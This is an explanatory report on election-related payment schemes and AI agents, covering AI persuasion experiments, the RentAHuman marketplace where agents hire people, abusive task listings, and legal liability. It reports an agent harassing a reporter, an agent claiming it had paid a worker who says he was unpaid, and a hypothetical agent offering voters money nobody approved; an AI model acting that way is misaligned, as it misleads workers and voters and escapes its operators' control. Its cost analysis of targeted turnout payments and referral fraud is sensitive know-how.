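Persuasion means changing someone's mind, and mobilization means getting someone who already agrees to act. Most of the paid programs of recent years were meant to mobilize people.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. British participants chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. To count as having signed, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

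Packing the conversation with information about the issue was among the best ways to shift opinion, but it produced the smallest increase in signatures (16.2 points) of the eight strategies in the second experiment. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced an increase of 21.2 points, and letting the AI combine all the strategies produced 23.7. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while the opinion changes came mainly from people who did not.

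America PAC paid for these same acts. Suppose a campaign texts 1,000 people at three cents each, ten reply, and the conversation works as well on them as it did in the second experiment. The campaign would get about two additional signatures for $30, while America PAC offered $100 for one in Pennsylvania. This comparison is biased in the chatbot's favor, because the researchers paid participants to sit through the conversation, and people who answer a political text may already have been likely to sign. It also leaves out the publicity that Musk's money bought. Still, a campaign that wants signatures may find it cheaper to have a chatbot persuade people to sign than to pay them.

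AI had a similar effect on donations, but it was short-lived. In a separate test by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who chatted with an AI gave 14.7 pence more than those who chatted with professional fundraisers. When participants could donate again about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect.

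Signing something or giving a few pence is different from voting, and no published field trial appears to have measured whether contact with an AI raises turnout. Lin and colleagues analyzed how likely people said they were to vote, but that is weak evidence compared with voter files, which show who voted.

Because few people reply, comparing turnout between voters who were texted and voters who weren't can't reliably detect the effect of AI conversations. Texts from friends raised turnout by an estimated 8.3 points, which is a generous guess for an AI conversation. Even with an effect that large, if only 0.9 percent of the people texted have a conversation, turnout among everyone texted rises by about 0.07 points. A trial that texted half of 1.1 million voters would have a margin of error of almost 0.2 points, more than twice the effect.

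A better design would text everyone and randomize only those who reply, giving half of them the campaign's agent and half an agent that talks about something unrelated. If 10,000 people replied, that trial could reliably detect an effect of about three points. Defend Our Courts could have run it in Wisconsin at almost no extra cost. Even an 8.3-point effect among 10,000 people would have meant about 830 more voters from 1.1 million texts.

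### Simulated voters

Republican strategists also use AI to simulate how voters will react to events such as the Iran war, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Shirani and Bayati (2025) applied the method to turnout in *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents*. They created 20,000 simulated people from census records and a map of who followed whom on Twitter, and had language models decide what each one read, posted and felt about voting.

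Shirani and Bayati then simulated a Facebook experiment on 61 million users, in which researchers showed some users an election-day message encouraging them to vote and others a version that also named friends who had voted. As in the original experiment, messages naming friends raised simulated turnout more than plain ones, and the effect spread to people who had not received any message. The effect sizes did not match, which Shirani and Bayati attributed to the simulation's lack of offline contact and everyday distraction.

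Even the matching pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. The Facebook study appeared in 2012 and is well known, so its findings were very likely in the models' training data, and the models may have been reproducing them. The researchers also had a model assign each simulated person a political stance and a tendency to vote, and they used a less capable model to simulate people with less education. Those choices are reasonable, but they affect the results.

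A campaign could use such a simulation to drop the worst of twenty draft messages before spending money on the rest, but not to learn how many votes a message will bring in. The simulation also won't show how many people delete the text unread unless someone enters that rate first.

### Company safeguards and disclosure

Model companies could refuse to let campaigns use their systems for conversations with voters. In 2024 OpenAI suspended chatbots that imitated two presidential candidates, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., but Kennedy's returned on another company's model, as the Social Science Research Council noted. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which researchers asked models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to argue about immigration or the minimum wage. The models complied every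 time. Compliance was reasonable because arguing about the minimum wage is lawful and common, but it means that models are unlikely to refuse a campaign with an ordinary persuasive purpose. The experiment did not test whether a model would refuse to offer a voter money.

The law has mostly dealt with whether voters are told they are talking to a machine. North Dakota and California require campaigns to disclose a virtual assistant in the first message, Javaid reported, and New Jersey was considering its own disclosure rule. According to Deseret News (2026), 29 states ban political deepfakes (AI-generated images, video or voices) or require labels on them, but those laws don't cover what a chatbot writes about a candidate. No federal rule requires disclosure of AI texts.

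AI phone calls face a stricter rule than texts sent by a person. After a fake Joe Biden voice told New Hampshire residents to skip the 2024 primary, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under federal telephone law, so a campaign generally needs a person's consent before using one to call their cell phone. A Republican operative told Axios that AI agents making persuasive calls were "on the horizon". The consent requirement gives campaigns a good reason to stay with texts, where a person can send the first message and software can continue the conversation.

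Some campaigns voluntarily disclose that they use AI. Defend Our Courts' message began by offering help from "a virtual assistant", though not every reader will take that to mean AI. Convos encourages its clients to be open about using AI, and one of its founders, Andrew Missey, says some people are more willing to reply when they know.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested how disclosure might hurt a campaign. They asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a campaign's plan to contact voters about an issue they cared about. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an AI chatbot would make contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people found the AI version less acceptable and more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. They also trusted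 the organization behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future campaign contact. Openly stating an aim to persuade had similar negative effects, whether a human or a chatbot made contact.

The AI version did not have the same consistent effect on people's willingness to take part, which fits Missey's experience. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. So a disclosure rule probably won't protect voters from being persuaded, but the campaign's reputation could suffer, and campaigns seem to have noticed. Santalucia told NPR that his clients keep quiet partly because it is "very muddy" how the public will come to see the tool.

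## The marketplace where AI agents hire people

The campaigns that texted voters in 2026 used AI agents to talk to people, not to hire them. Agents can also hire people through a human-task marketplace, an online service where software can post a task, choose a worker and pay on completion. The best known is RentAHuman, which software engineer Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched on February 1, 2026.

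### How an agent hires someone

A developer first connects an AI agent to the site through either an API (a set of commands that one program can send to another) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving language models access to outside tools. The agent can then search the workers' profiles by location and hourly rate, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). It either messages one person directly or posts a public listing, called a "bounty," and picks from the people who apply.

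The platform holds the agent's money in escrow while the work is under way. The worker uploads proof, typically a photo with time or location data attached, and the agent checks it against the task. If the agent approves the proof, the platform pays the worker in cryptocurrency, through the payment company Stripe or in site credit, and keeps a cut.

In principle, nobody has to step in between the listing and the payment. Shor's network in Moldova used bots to count posts but still needed people to judge them. Someone does have to set up and fund the agent. According to a researcher cited by The Debrief, the money comes from the agent's human operator, not from the AI.

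RentAHuman also adds little to what AI agents could already do. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Debrief that the site had only made it "a little easier to hook up your agentic AI system" to a service like TaskRabbit or Upwork. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent with a user's card details or login can already hire people through ordinary freelance sites. Closing RentAHuman would therefore not stop agents from hiring people.

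### Many workers, few jobs

About 130 people signed up for RentAHuman on its first night. Its home page now advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, but a basic profile is free, so the number mostly measures curiosity. An Iranian attorney signed up to see the site as a worker would, and learned during registration that bounties were not available in his country.

By March, Becher reported, about 590,000 workers were competing for 11,300 bounties, and Tani said that people had completed more than 5,500 jobs. That is less than one completed job per hundred workers.

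The marketplace probably overstated its number of bounties. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, the independent researchers Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report downloading every public listing on February 20 and finding 303, while the home page showed 12,049 bounties. One listing can seek hundreds of workers, and the 303 listings had exactly 12,049 places in total, so the site was apparently counting places.

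Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, spent two days offering himself for hire to AI agents and earned nothing, even after cutting his rate to $5 an hour. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each, but the flyers weren't ready when he arrived. Every task he tried was advertising for an AI startup, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

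The typical paid job became holding up a sign saying that an AI had hired the person holding it. In October a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, paid someone $70 to do this for two hours in Budapest (Pérez Colomé, 2026). The same article, *Hire a human*, quotes Liteplo as saying that most listings still come from humans "who run or use agents."

### What the 303 listings asked for

The listings Mehta and Deshkumar studied covered the site's first weeks, from February 5 to 20. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of the listings paid under $10. The site sells physical presence, but workers could do 91.7 percent of the tasks remotely.

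The two researchers separately marked each listing as a security concern or not, agreed on most, and settled the rest by discussion. They sorted the abusive listings into six kinds.

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker | Most places in one listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts for someone else's use | 8 | $13 | 100 |
| Posing as another person, for example in job interviews | 4 | $60 an hour | 1 |
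| Gathering or checking information on places and people | 12 | $10 | 10 |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | 500 |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | 1 |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | 50 |

The social media listings bought follows and comments. At $1 each, 500 follows cost $500, and they come from real people's accounts, so a platform looking for bots would find nothing unusual. InfoLider's staff in Moldova had to find their 200 or so posters by phone, while one listing here could seek 500 people at once. But $1 would not buy 100 posts a month, which take much more work than following a page.

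In the referral listings, workers used the poster's referral link to sign up for a cryptocurrency exchange or other financial service and passed its identity check. The poster presumably collected the service's bonus for each new customer and paid the worker $3 to $5 of it.

Political referral payments are vulnerable to the same trick. America PAC originally offered $47 for each registered swing-state voter referred to its petition who signed. Anyone who hired such voters at $4 each to sign and name him as their referrer would have made $43 per signer. The PAC's checks might not have caught this, because the signers and their details would have been real. Nobody has documented such a scheme, and RentAHuman did not exist then, but the profit is large enough that a campaign offering referral money now should expect one.

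Escrow protects workers less than it seems to. One of the researchers applied for a $1 listing, followed the Instagram page it named and sent a screenshot. The poster kept the follow but never accepted the application or paid. Of the 37 listings the site marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places, which suggests that other posters may have done the same, though some may have given up on a task and closed it. A campaign could collect petition signatures this way without paying for them.

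Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether simple screening could have caught the abuse. They wrote seven rules that looked for requests to create accounts, shared passwords, payment or contact outside the site, login codes, impersonation, large numbers of low-paid places, and paid follows. The rules flagged 52 listings, and the researchers judged 51 of them abusive and one harmless.

That result is probably too optimistic. The researchers wrote the rules after labeling the listings and tested them on the same ones. They also confirmed two borderline listings as abusive after the rules had flagged them. The six kinds of abuse contain only 35 listings, so at least 16 of the 51 belong to none of them. Posters who know the rules can reword a listing or split it into smaller ones. None of the rules concerns elections, and a listing that offered $100 for a petition signature could pass all seven.

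### Who is behind a listing

RentAHuman's server gives each poster an identifier that depends on how the poster connected, so Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each listing was posted. People or programs using the website posted 204 listings, while 52 came through the API and 47 through MCP. The researchers call the API and MCP programmatic channels, and together these account for 99 listings, or 32.7 percent.

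A listing that arrives through a programmatic channel does not prove that an AI agent decided to hire someone. A person can write the listing and send it through the API, or approve each step that an agent proposes over MCP. An ordinary script with no AI could also post it.

The researchers did find strong signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 listings, with a median gap of 28 seconds between them. Many titles were nearly identical. A system called GroundAssist asked workers to phone an organization, in one case a public library, and send the answers to a web address where software could collect them. Some of its listings gave an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake more likely to come from a program than a person. GroundAssist's listings closely match how Liteplo's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, describes the business: "turning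 humans into API's endpoints."

The 99 listings are a minimum for automated posting, because a program can also operate the website through a browser and look like a person. But a script would leave the same traces as an AI agent, so the number posted by autonomous agents is unknown and could be lower than 99.

Many real cases probably fall somewhere in between. In March an agent called Lobsty Klawfman hired a Mexican content creator, Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, for $270 to release a lobster into the sea. Wilkins's *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a…* quotes its anonymous operators as saying that the agent came up with the idea and picked Alvarez from about 70 candidates, and that they stepped in only a few times. But the agent couldn't watch video, so the operators told it that his footage did not show the release, and it then scolded him in public. The agent wrote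 that the $270 had left escrow, while Alvarez complained that he had not been paid.

Workers can see even less about who posted a task than the researchers could. The site labels each poster by type, and 300 of the 303 listings were labeled "human," including all 99 from the programmatic channels. Two were labeled "other" and one "founder." The "human" label may well have been accurate for most listings, but applicants could not use it to tell whether a person or a program had posted the task. Names did not help either, since the account with 20 listings used "User," "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times.

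Labels have since become more varied but no more reliable. Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, analyzed 779 listings and found 676 labeled as human, 72 as an agent or bot and 31 as "other." He told Pérez Colomé that no one can verify the labels from the public data.

Workers may not know the purpose of a task either. Somebody in Porto earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, and the listing gave no reason. Marçal's clippers in Brazil knew which candidate they were promoting, and the people who signed Musk's petition knew whose money it was. But someone who takes a political job through a marketplace might not know whether a campaign, a company or a foreign government is paying, and has no way to check. This matters legally because US law bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections.

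### Political tasks and the platforms' rules

Nobody has documented a political task on RentAHuman or a similar service. None of the six kinds of abuse that Mehta and Deshkumar identify is political. Less than three weeks before the midterms, Pérez Colomé named marketing campaigns, creative tasks, field research and hiring among the most frequent assignments and did not mention elections. This is weak evidence that political tasks don't exist, because the February listings date from nine months before the election and a campaign could easily describe a political job as marketing.

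The first political use of RentAHuman may well be innocent. Its home page invites customers to put a sign "on a busy corner" and shows a map of foot traffic in San Francisco beside a campaign budget. Paying someone to hold a candidate's sign is ordinary campaign work, and it is lawful for the same reason that paying a canvasser is.

The page has no rule on elections. Smaller services' rules vary. patxin, which sells human judgment to companies, bans illegal tasks and money laundering but does not mention elections. It also bans tasks designed to extract workers' personal information, which would arguably rule out a petition like America PAC's. Terac's *Opportunity Policy* expressly allows tasks on "political opinions and civic engagement" if the poster conducts them professionally. That wording suits a survey, but paying people to sign a petition is also civic engagement.

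Model developers also set their own rules. Anthropic, whose model Claude can connect to RentAHuman, applies its *Usage Policy* (2026) to agents as well as chatbots and may cut off users who break it. A new version took effect on November 12, nine days after the midterms. It dropped the blanket ban on personalized vote targeting, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). Campaigns may therefore have more room to use Claude to choose whom to approach. Cards Against Humanity used a broker's voter records for that step of its payment scheme.

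### Who the employer is

James Mixon, managing attorney at a California appeals court, gives the example in *AI is hiring* (2026) of someone who breaks an ankle while photographing warehouse equipment for an AI agent. That person's employer is hard to identify.

The agent can't be the legally responsible party because it is not a legal person and can neither owe wages nor be sued. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian attorney who signed up for the site, lists the other candidates as the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account and the platform.

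Under the terms of older marketplaces, an agent would be a tool and the account holder would be the hirer. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* binds anyone who uses the site, "including by automated means," and requires them to be an adult with authority to bind themselves or their company. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* make the client responsible for defining the task and approving the worker, even if the client uses a feature that speeds up the choice. By contrast, KlawWorker, a small service for AI agents, makes finished work the property of "the hiring AI Agent." Since an agent can't own anything, a court would have to ignore that clause or look for the person behind the agent.

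Treating the account holder as the hirer seems sensible, and it fits Krook's description of a user delegating to an agent, which then delegates to a worker. The rule is harder to apply when the agent hires someone for a task the user never asked for, especially if the task is a crime, because criminal liability usually depends on a person's intent.

Whether the worker is an employee or an independent contractor is a separate dispute. The JURIST commentary argues that the more exactly software specifies a task, the stronger the case that the worker is an employee. But workers on RentAHuman set their own rates and can turn jobs down, which suggests they are contractors. Courts have disagreed even about Uber drivers. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that they were entitled to the minimum wage, while an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers in January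 2026.

Someone hired to do political work may have trouble finding out whom to sue. The canvassers and signers who sued America PAC over unpaid money knew whose petition it was, but a worker on RentAHuman might have only a display name that the poster can change. The platform's payment records could be more useful. The JURIST author found that payments ran through ordinary cards and bank transfers, which normally lead back to a named person or company, whereas a cryptocurrency payment may lead only to a wallet.

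## How the cases compare, and what an AI agent would change

Between 2015 and 2026, campaigns and their backers in three countries offered people money for many kinds of acts connected with an election.

| Scheme | Act paid for | Who could collect | How the payer checked | What software did | Rule applied | Time from offer to decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles lottery, 2015 | Voting for a school board | One voter, picked at random | List of who voted | Nothing documented | None; the state allowed it | No decision | Prize paid; California banned such offers from 2026 |
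| Cards Against Humanity, 2024 | An apology, a voting plan and a post insulting Trump | People who had skipped the 2020 election | Voter records; no check on voting afterwards | Looked up applicants and priced them | None | No decision | Company appeared to stop within weeks |
| America PAC, 2024 | Signing a petition, referring signers | Registered voters in seven states | Signers' and referrers' details | Collected signatures and recorded who referred whom | Lottery law, then fraud law | 16 days to the lottery ruling, 726 to the fraud settlement | No lottery found; settlement terms undisclosed |
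| Musk in Wisconsin, 2025 | Signing a petition and, in one post, having voted | Registered Wisconsin voters | Signers' details | Collected signatures | State bribery statute | 516 days | No charges |
| Texas Majority PAC, 2026 | A one-hour class, which the PAC calls training | People who seldom vote | Not documented | Hosted the class | None so far | No decision | Manager fired; no public charges |
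| Pablo Marçal, 2024 | Posting video clips | Makers of the most-viewed clips | View counts | Spread the clips and counted views | Misuse of the media | First order before the vote, appeal ruling 14 months after it | Eight-year ban and a fine |
| Shor's network in Moldova, 2024–25 | Votes, posts and protests | People who passed an identity check | Polling-station totals, ballot photos, links | Enrolled people, counted posts, moved money | Bans on vote buying and illegal party financing | Varied; police raids came before the 2025 vote | Fines for over 30,000 people; Shor still in Moscow |

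In the United States, the law clearly covers payment for voting itself. Payment for an act closely related to voting is contested, usually over whether the payer really wanted a vote. Paying people to persuade others is mostly regulated through disclosure. A committee that pays someone to post a video or talk to friends has to report the spending, and few rules require more than that.

Clear legal coverage has not led to punishment in the United States. None of the payers in the table's five American rows has faced a bribery charge, and the suits that Musk and America PAC settled were about fraud. Brazil barred the candidate who gained from the clips but did not punish the people who made them. Moldova could not reach Shor, so it fined the people he had paid.

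### How four offers fare

Suppose an American campaign committee is considering four offers in a year with a federal contest on the ballot: $25 for voting, $25 for a registered voter's signature on a petition, $25 for each friend recruited, and a $10,000 prize for the supporter whose post gets the most views.

The committee commits a federal crime as soon as it offers $25 for voting, assuming it acts willfully. According to the Justice Department, an appeals court held in *United States v. Boards* (1993) that "voting" includes applying for an absentee ballot, because an absentee voter has to apply first. That case was about forged applications, but the definition applies throughout the statute, so paying someone to request a mail ballot is probably as illegal as paying them to vote. Cards Against Humanity's offer was harder to challenge because it involved a written plan, which nobody needs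 in order to vote.

Lottery law doesn't strengthen the case against a flat $25 payment to voters. Neither does consumer law if the committee pays what it promised, because it hasn't deceived anyone. Campaign finance law would require the committee to report the payments, and in doing so it would in effect admit to buying votes.

The offer for a signature is the contested one. A federal prosecutor would have to show that the committee meant to get people to register, but a prosecutor using California's new section would not, because it bans any payment that depends on registration status. If the committee awards the money by a draw, lottery law may also apply. America PAC escaped a lottery claim by showing that it had hand-picked its winners, but the same evidence then helped the people suing it for fraud. According to InternetUA's *Суд не повірив у випадковість* (2026), a Ukrainian news report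 on the August ruling in Texas, Judge Pitman noted that the PAC had used a form to assess candidates by age, marital status, children, criminal record and social media activity. A campaign that calls a prize random is therefore lying unless it chooses the winners by chance, in which case it may be running a lottery.

Whether a committee can legally pay $25 per recruited friend depends on what the friend is asked to do. If the friend signs a petition or listens to a pitch, the recruiter is doing campaign work. If the friend registers, the federal ban on paying people to register does not cover the recruiter's fee unless she shares it with the friend. The Justice Department does, however, tell prosecutors to consider charging organizations whose per-registration pay leads canvassers to forge forms. If the friend votes, Wisconsin's bribery statute, read literally, forbids the fee. If the committee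 doesn't pay the recruiter, she can sue under contract or wage law, as America PAC's canvasser did. Campaign finance law limits the program only if the committee coordinates it with a candidate, and the FEC's 2024 opinion on canvassing strangers may not cover recruiting friends.

Bribery law probably does not cover the prize for the best post, because the winner need not vote or register, but lottery law might. Courts in many states ask whether skill or luck mostly decides who wins, and a ranking by views involves both, since a platform's recommendation system can make an ordinary clip popular. Federal rules on paid endorsements are about products, so they are of little use against a post that praises a candidate. The committee would report the prize in its filings, but viewers of the winning clip would see no sign of it.

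Viewers in the European Union have more protection. Since October 2025, political ads there have had to carry a label and disclose who paid, how much, and which election they concern, according to The Decoder's *US campaigns now run on AI at nearly every step*. Targeting people for political ads also requires their explicit, separate consent. Canada is closer to the United States. A policy brief published by Mila, a Montreal AI institute, argues that Canadian election law does not yet cover AI chatbots used for political persuasion.

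American regulators have added little on AI. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) recounts that in 2024 the FEC declined to write binding rules on AI-generated campaign content and said only that its existing ban on misrepresentation applies whatever the technology. The article also says that the commission's authority does not extend to PACs. That is roughly right about the misrepresentation ban, which mainly targets candidates and their agents, but too broad in general, since PACs file their spending reports with the commission.

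### An offer that nobody approved

People set the terms in all seven schemes, so a court could ask what they intended. When an agent composes its own messages, there might be nobody whose intent a court could examine. Suppose a campaign gives an agent a list of supporters, a payment account and an instruction to raise turnout, and the agent texts a supporter an offer of $25 for voting that nobody at the campaign wrote, read or wanted.

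A civil court would have little trouble holding the campaign responsible for an ordinary mistake by its agent. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers "electronic agents," programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Such a program can bind a person to a contract if its action is legally attributable to that person, but Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026) points out that courts still have to decide when it is. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline to a refund policy its chatbot had invented (Agent Liability EU, *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*). *California AB 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

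That California law would do little about the $25 offer. It applies when a plaintiff claims that AI harmed them, and a voter who was offered $25 would struggle to explain how they were harmed, as the plaintiffs who sued Musk in Wisconsin did.

Agency law, which governs when one person answers for another's acts, is also an awkward fit. The standard definition, which *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) quotes, describes one person agreeing that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, and software is not a person. Scholars have proposed ways around this. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarizes Lior's argument that courts can find the responsible party or parties by asking who was involved, who supervised and who could directly control the agent. Lior would hold them strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault. Riedl and Desai would treat AI agents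 as "legal actors" that can have duties without being legal persons.

These repairs still leave a problem with the remedy. Much of agency law protects outsiders who relied on what the agent said. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a voter who gets a message from the campaign's own number can reasonably believe that the campaign stands behind it. But a voter who relies on this offer by voting and taking the $25 has also broken the law, so no court will order the campaign to pay him.

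Criminal liability depends on what somebody knew. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that software can carry out a forbidden act but cannot have a guilty mind, and that even a company's criminal liability requires a culpable person whose intent the court can attribute to the company. A human canvasser who offers a voter $25 commits a crime, and a court may be able to hold the campaign responsible through him, even if he ignored his instructions. If an AI agent makes the same offer, there may be nobody whose intent a court can attribute to the campaign, and the only person who knowingly broke the federal ban could be the voter who takes the money.

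The campaign's ignorance protects it only while it is genuine. Once a staff member has read the message and left the agent running, the campaign knows about it. Federal courts also treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge, so refusing to look at the agent's messages for fear of what they contain is no defense. The harder case is a campaign that never thought about what its agent might offer. Such a campaign is careless, perhaps reckless, but the Justice Department reads the main federal ban as requiring a willful violation.

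Two other rules require less proof of intent. The misdemeanor form of section 597 does not require willfulness, although a judge would probably still want proof that some person knew about the offer. Civil fraud covers reckless statements, which is why Musk's state of mind mattered in the Texas suits. Perversely, a campaign that lets an agent make careless offers of money could face a stronger claim over the promises it breaks than over the votes it pays for.

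Krook calls this kind of problem a responsibility gap. He proposes holding users strictly liable for commonly known risks and making it an offense to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. Under strict liability, prosecutors would not have to prove what anyone at the campaign knew. That is easier to defend for a civil fine, but hard to defend for a felony that carries five years in prison, because a volunteer group whose texting tool malfunctioned would face the same charge as a professional vote buyer.

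Legislators have so far concentrated on preventing defendants from blaming the AI. Under a Missouri House bill, an AI system could not bear fault, and any attempt to shift blame solely onto one would be void. Several states have considered making companies pay for losses caused by their chatbots' misleading information, according to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* Such a law would help a recruit whom an agent had misinformed about her pay.

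Florida has pursued developers instead. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* relies on a state law that treats anyone who aids a crime as a principal in it. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that Uthmeier has since proposed criminal penalties for companies with "practical control" over an AI product that takes part in a crime. In the $25 offer example, that approach would shift attention from the campaign that set the goal to a model company that may not have known about the election. It makes more sense when authorities cannot reach the campaign.

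None of these measures concerns elections, and neither does the June 2026 executive order that directed the Justice Department to prioritize crimes involving AI agents. Baker McKenzie describes that order as aimed at hacking. No court appears to have ruled on a case in which an AI agent offered a voter money.

The gap may be narrower at trial than on paper. The Justice Department observes that bribery, unlike voter intimidation, leaves concrete evidence in the form of the payment. An agent can also leave its instructions, its messages and a record of every tool it used, if someone keeps them. Jurors who read an instruction such as "get these people to the polls and spend the budget however works best" could infer what its author expected, much as the jury did in *United States v. Canales*.

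### Thousands of private offers

Musk's Wisconsin offer was a single public post, and the state's attorney general sued over it within 16 hours. An AI agent could send 3,000 voters individually worded offers with different sums and perhaps different conditions, and some of those offers might be lawful and others not.

Private offers from an AI agent would lack the publicity that counted in Carl Brown's favor in *Brown v. Hartlage*. They would also make it harder to extend the leniency that Gruenke showed Musk for correcting his post. A campaign can replace a public post in a minute, but to withdraw private offers it has to work out which ones were illegal and write to each recipient, some of whom may already have voted.

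Private offers would not stay secret for long. If each recipient had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the offer to a journalist or an election office, the chance of at least one report from 3,000 recipients would be about 95 percent. But a report would reveal only one message, not how many others were sent or what they said. People who accepted would have a reason to keep quiet, because accepting is also a crime.

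The low cost of making private offers also affects who can afford to make them. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, compare running many agents at once to directing a workforce. They expect well-funded groups to gain political influence from this, but add that widely available agents could help citizens' groups run campaigns they could not otherwise staff. That second point does not apply to paying voters, because agents could make the labor cheap for everyone but the payments would cost as much as before. The advantage would go to whoever had the most money to hand out.

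### Small payments and operators abroad

Federal law requires a political committee to name each person it pays more than $200 in a calendar year, or in an election cycle if it is a candidate's own committee. Payments to anyone who receives $200 or less appear only in the totals. A Pennsylvanian who signed America PAC's petition and referred one friend earned exactly $200, just short of the amount that requires naming. When a committee pays people through a vendor, its reports generally list the vendor but not the people the vendor paid.

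Bribery law has no such minimum, as the $5 payments in *State v. Huff* showed. But paying people in small sums reduces what the public can learn from the filings, where a reporter might see a single large payment to a technology company. Handling thousands of tiny payments used to take a lot of clerical work, which discouraged the practice, but software has mostly removed that obstacle.

Foreign nationals may not spend money on American elections, but the ban is hard to enforce against someone who never enters the country. Shor's network in Moldova still needed people on the ground, whom police could detain. An operator who ran an agent from abroad and hired workers through a marketplace would need fewer local organizers, though software would struggle to replace the ones who chased reluctant voters to the polls. Krook argues that such a worker's liability depends on what the worker knew,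 and someone paid $20 to hand out envelopes may know very little. If the operator were out of reach and the worker not liable, the authorities could pursue only the voters. Moldova did end up fining voters.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her coauthor Andrew Koh, who note that no system for identifying and registering AI agents yet exists. They describe making agents accountable either by tying each one to a legally responsible human or by giving it legal personhood and assets from which a court could collect a judgment. Either approach could work against a domestic campaign, though an agent with its own money could pay fines as a campaign expense, as Marçal could have. Neither would do much about a foreign operator who never registered.

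### What targeting saves

Targeting changes the cost of a turnout payment more than any other step that software handles. This is easiest to see in a local election with no federal contest, in a state that allows payments for turnout. If Shineman's 2012 count still holds, Alaska is the only such state left since California changed its law.

The figures in this example are invented. A town has 10,000 registered voters, 40 percent of whom would vote without payment. A group offers $20 to everyone who votes, and turnout rises to 43 percent. The town has 3,000 infrequent voters, whose turnout rises from 10 to 15 percent.

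| Who gets the $20 offer | People | Votes without it | Votes with it | Total cost | Cost per added vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 4,000 | 4,300 | $86,000 | $287 |
| Infrequent voters only | 3,000 | 300 | 450 | $9,000 | $60 |
| Everyone else | 7,000 | 3,700 | 3,850 | $77,000 | $513 |

When the group pays everyone, 4,000 of its 4,300 payments go to people who would have voted anyway. Restricting the offer to infrequent voters produces half the additional votes for about a tenth of the money. Each additional vote costs *p* × *b* / (*b* − *a*), where *p* is the payment, *a* is turnout without the offer and *b* is turnout with it. This cost is never below *p*, and it gets close to *p* only when hardly anyone offered the money would have voted without it.

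Most of the saving comes from not paying habitual voters, and little comes from infrequent voters responding more strongly. If infrequent voters' turnout had risen by only three points, as the town's did, each additional vote would still have cost about $87.

If the group sends the offer only to infrequent voters it expects to agree with it, and 80 percent of the 150 additional voters support its side, that side gains 120 votes and the other gains 30. The net gain of 90 votes costs $100 per vote and is worth about two percentage points of margin in a town where 4,150 people vote. The wording of the offer would not reveal this targeting, so a regulator would need to see the list of recipients.

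The example assumes that all 3,000 invented voters hear about the offer and believe it, but some real voters would not. It also leaves out the cost of finding people and checking that they voted. The five-point rise is close to what Panagopoulos's $25 offer achieved.

Cards Against Humanity used a purchased list in 2024 to sort people by how often they had voted, so this kind of sorting doesn't require an AI agent. An agent could refine it by asking people about their plans, which would bring the cost nearer to the $20 minimum if they answered honestly. They would have less reason to do so once they realized that reluctant voters got paid.

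## Ways to detect paid campaigns and the legal remedies available

A campaign that pays only the voters it expects to agree with it can word its offer neutrally, so investigators can't detect it from the offer's text and need other evidence. The available kinds of evidence differ in what they can prove and in how many innocent people they expose.

### What gives a paid campaign away

Public offers are the easiest to detect. Kaul could sue Musk within 16 hours because the terms were public on X. But Musk took the first post down after about half a day, so someone has to save copies of such offers. An election office could do that cheaply by archiving the websites and accounts of every committee registered with it.

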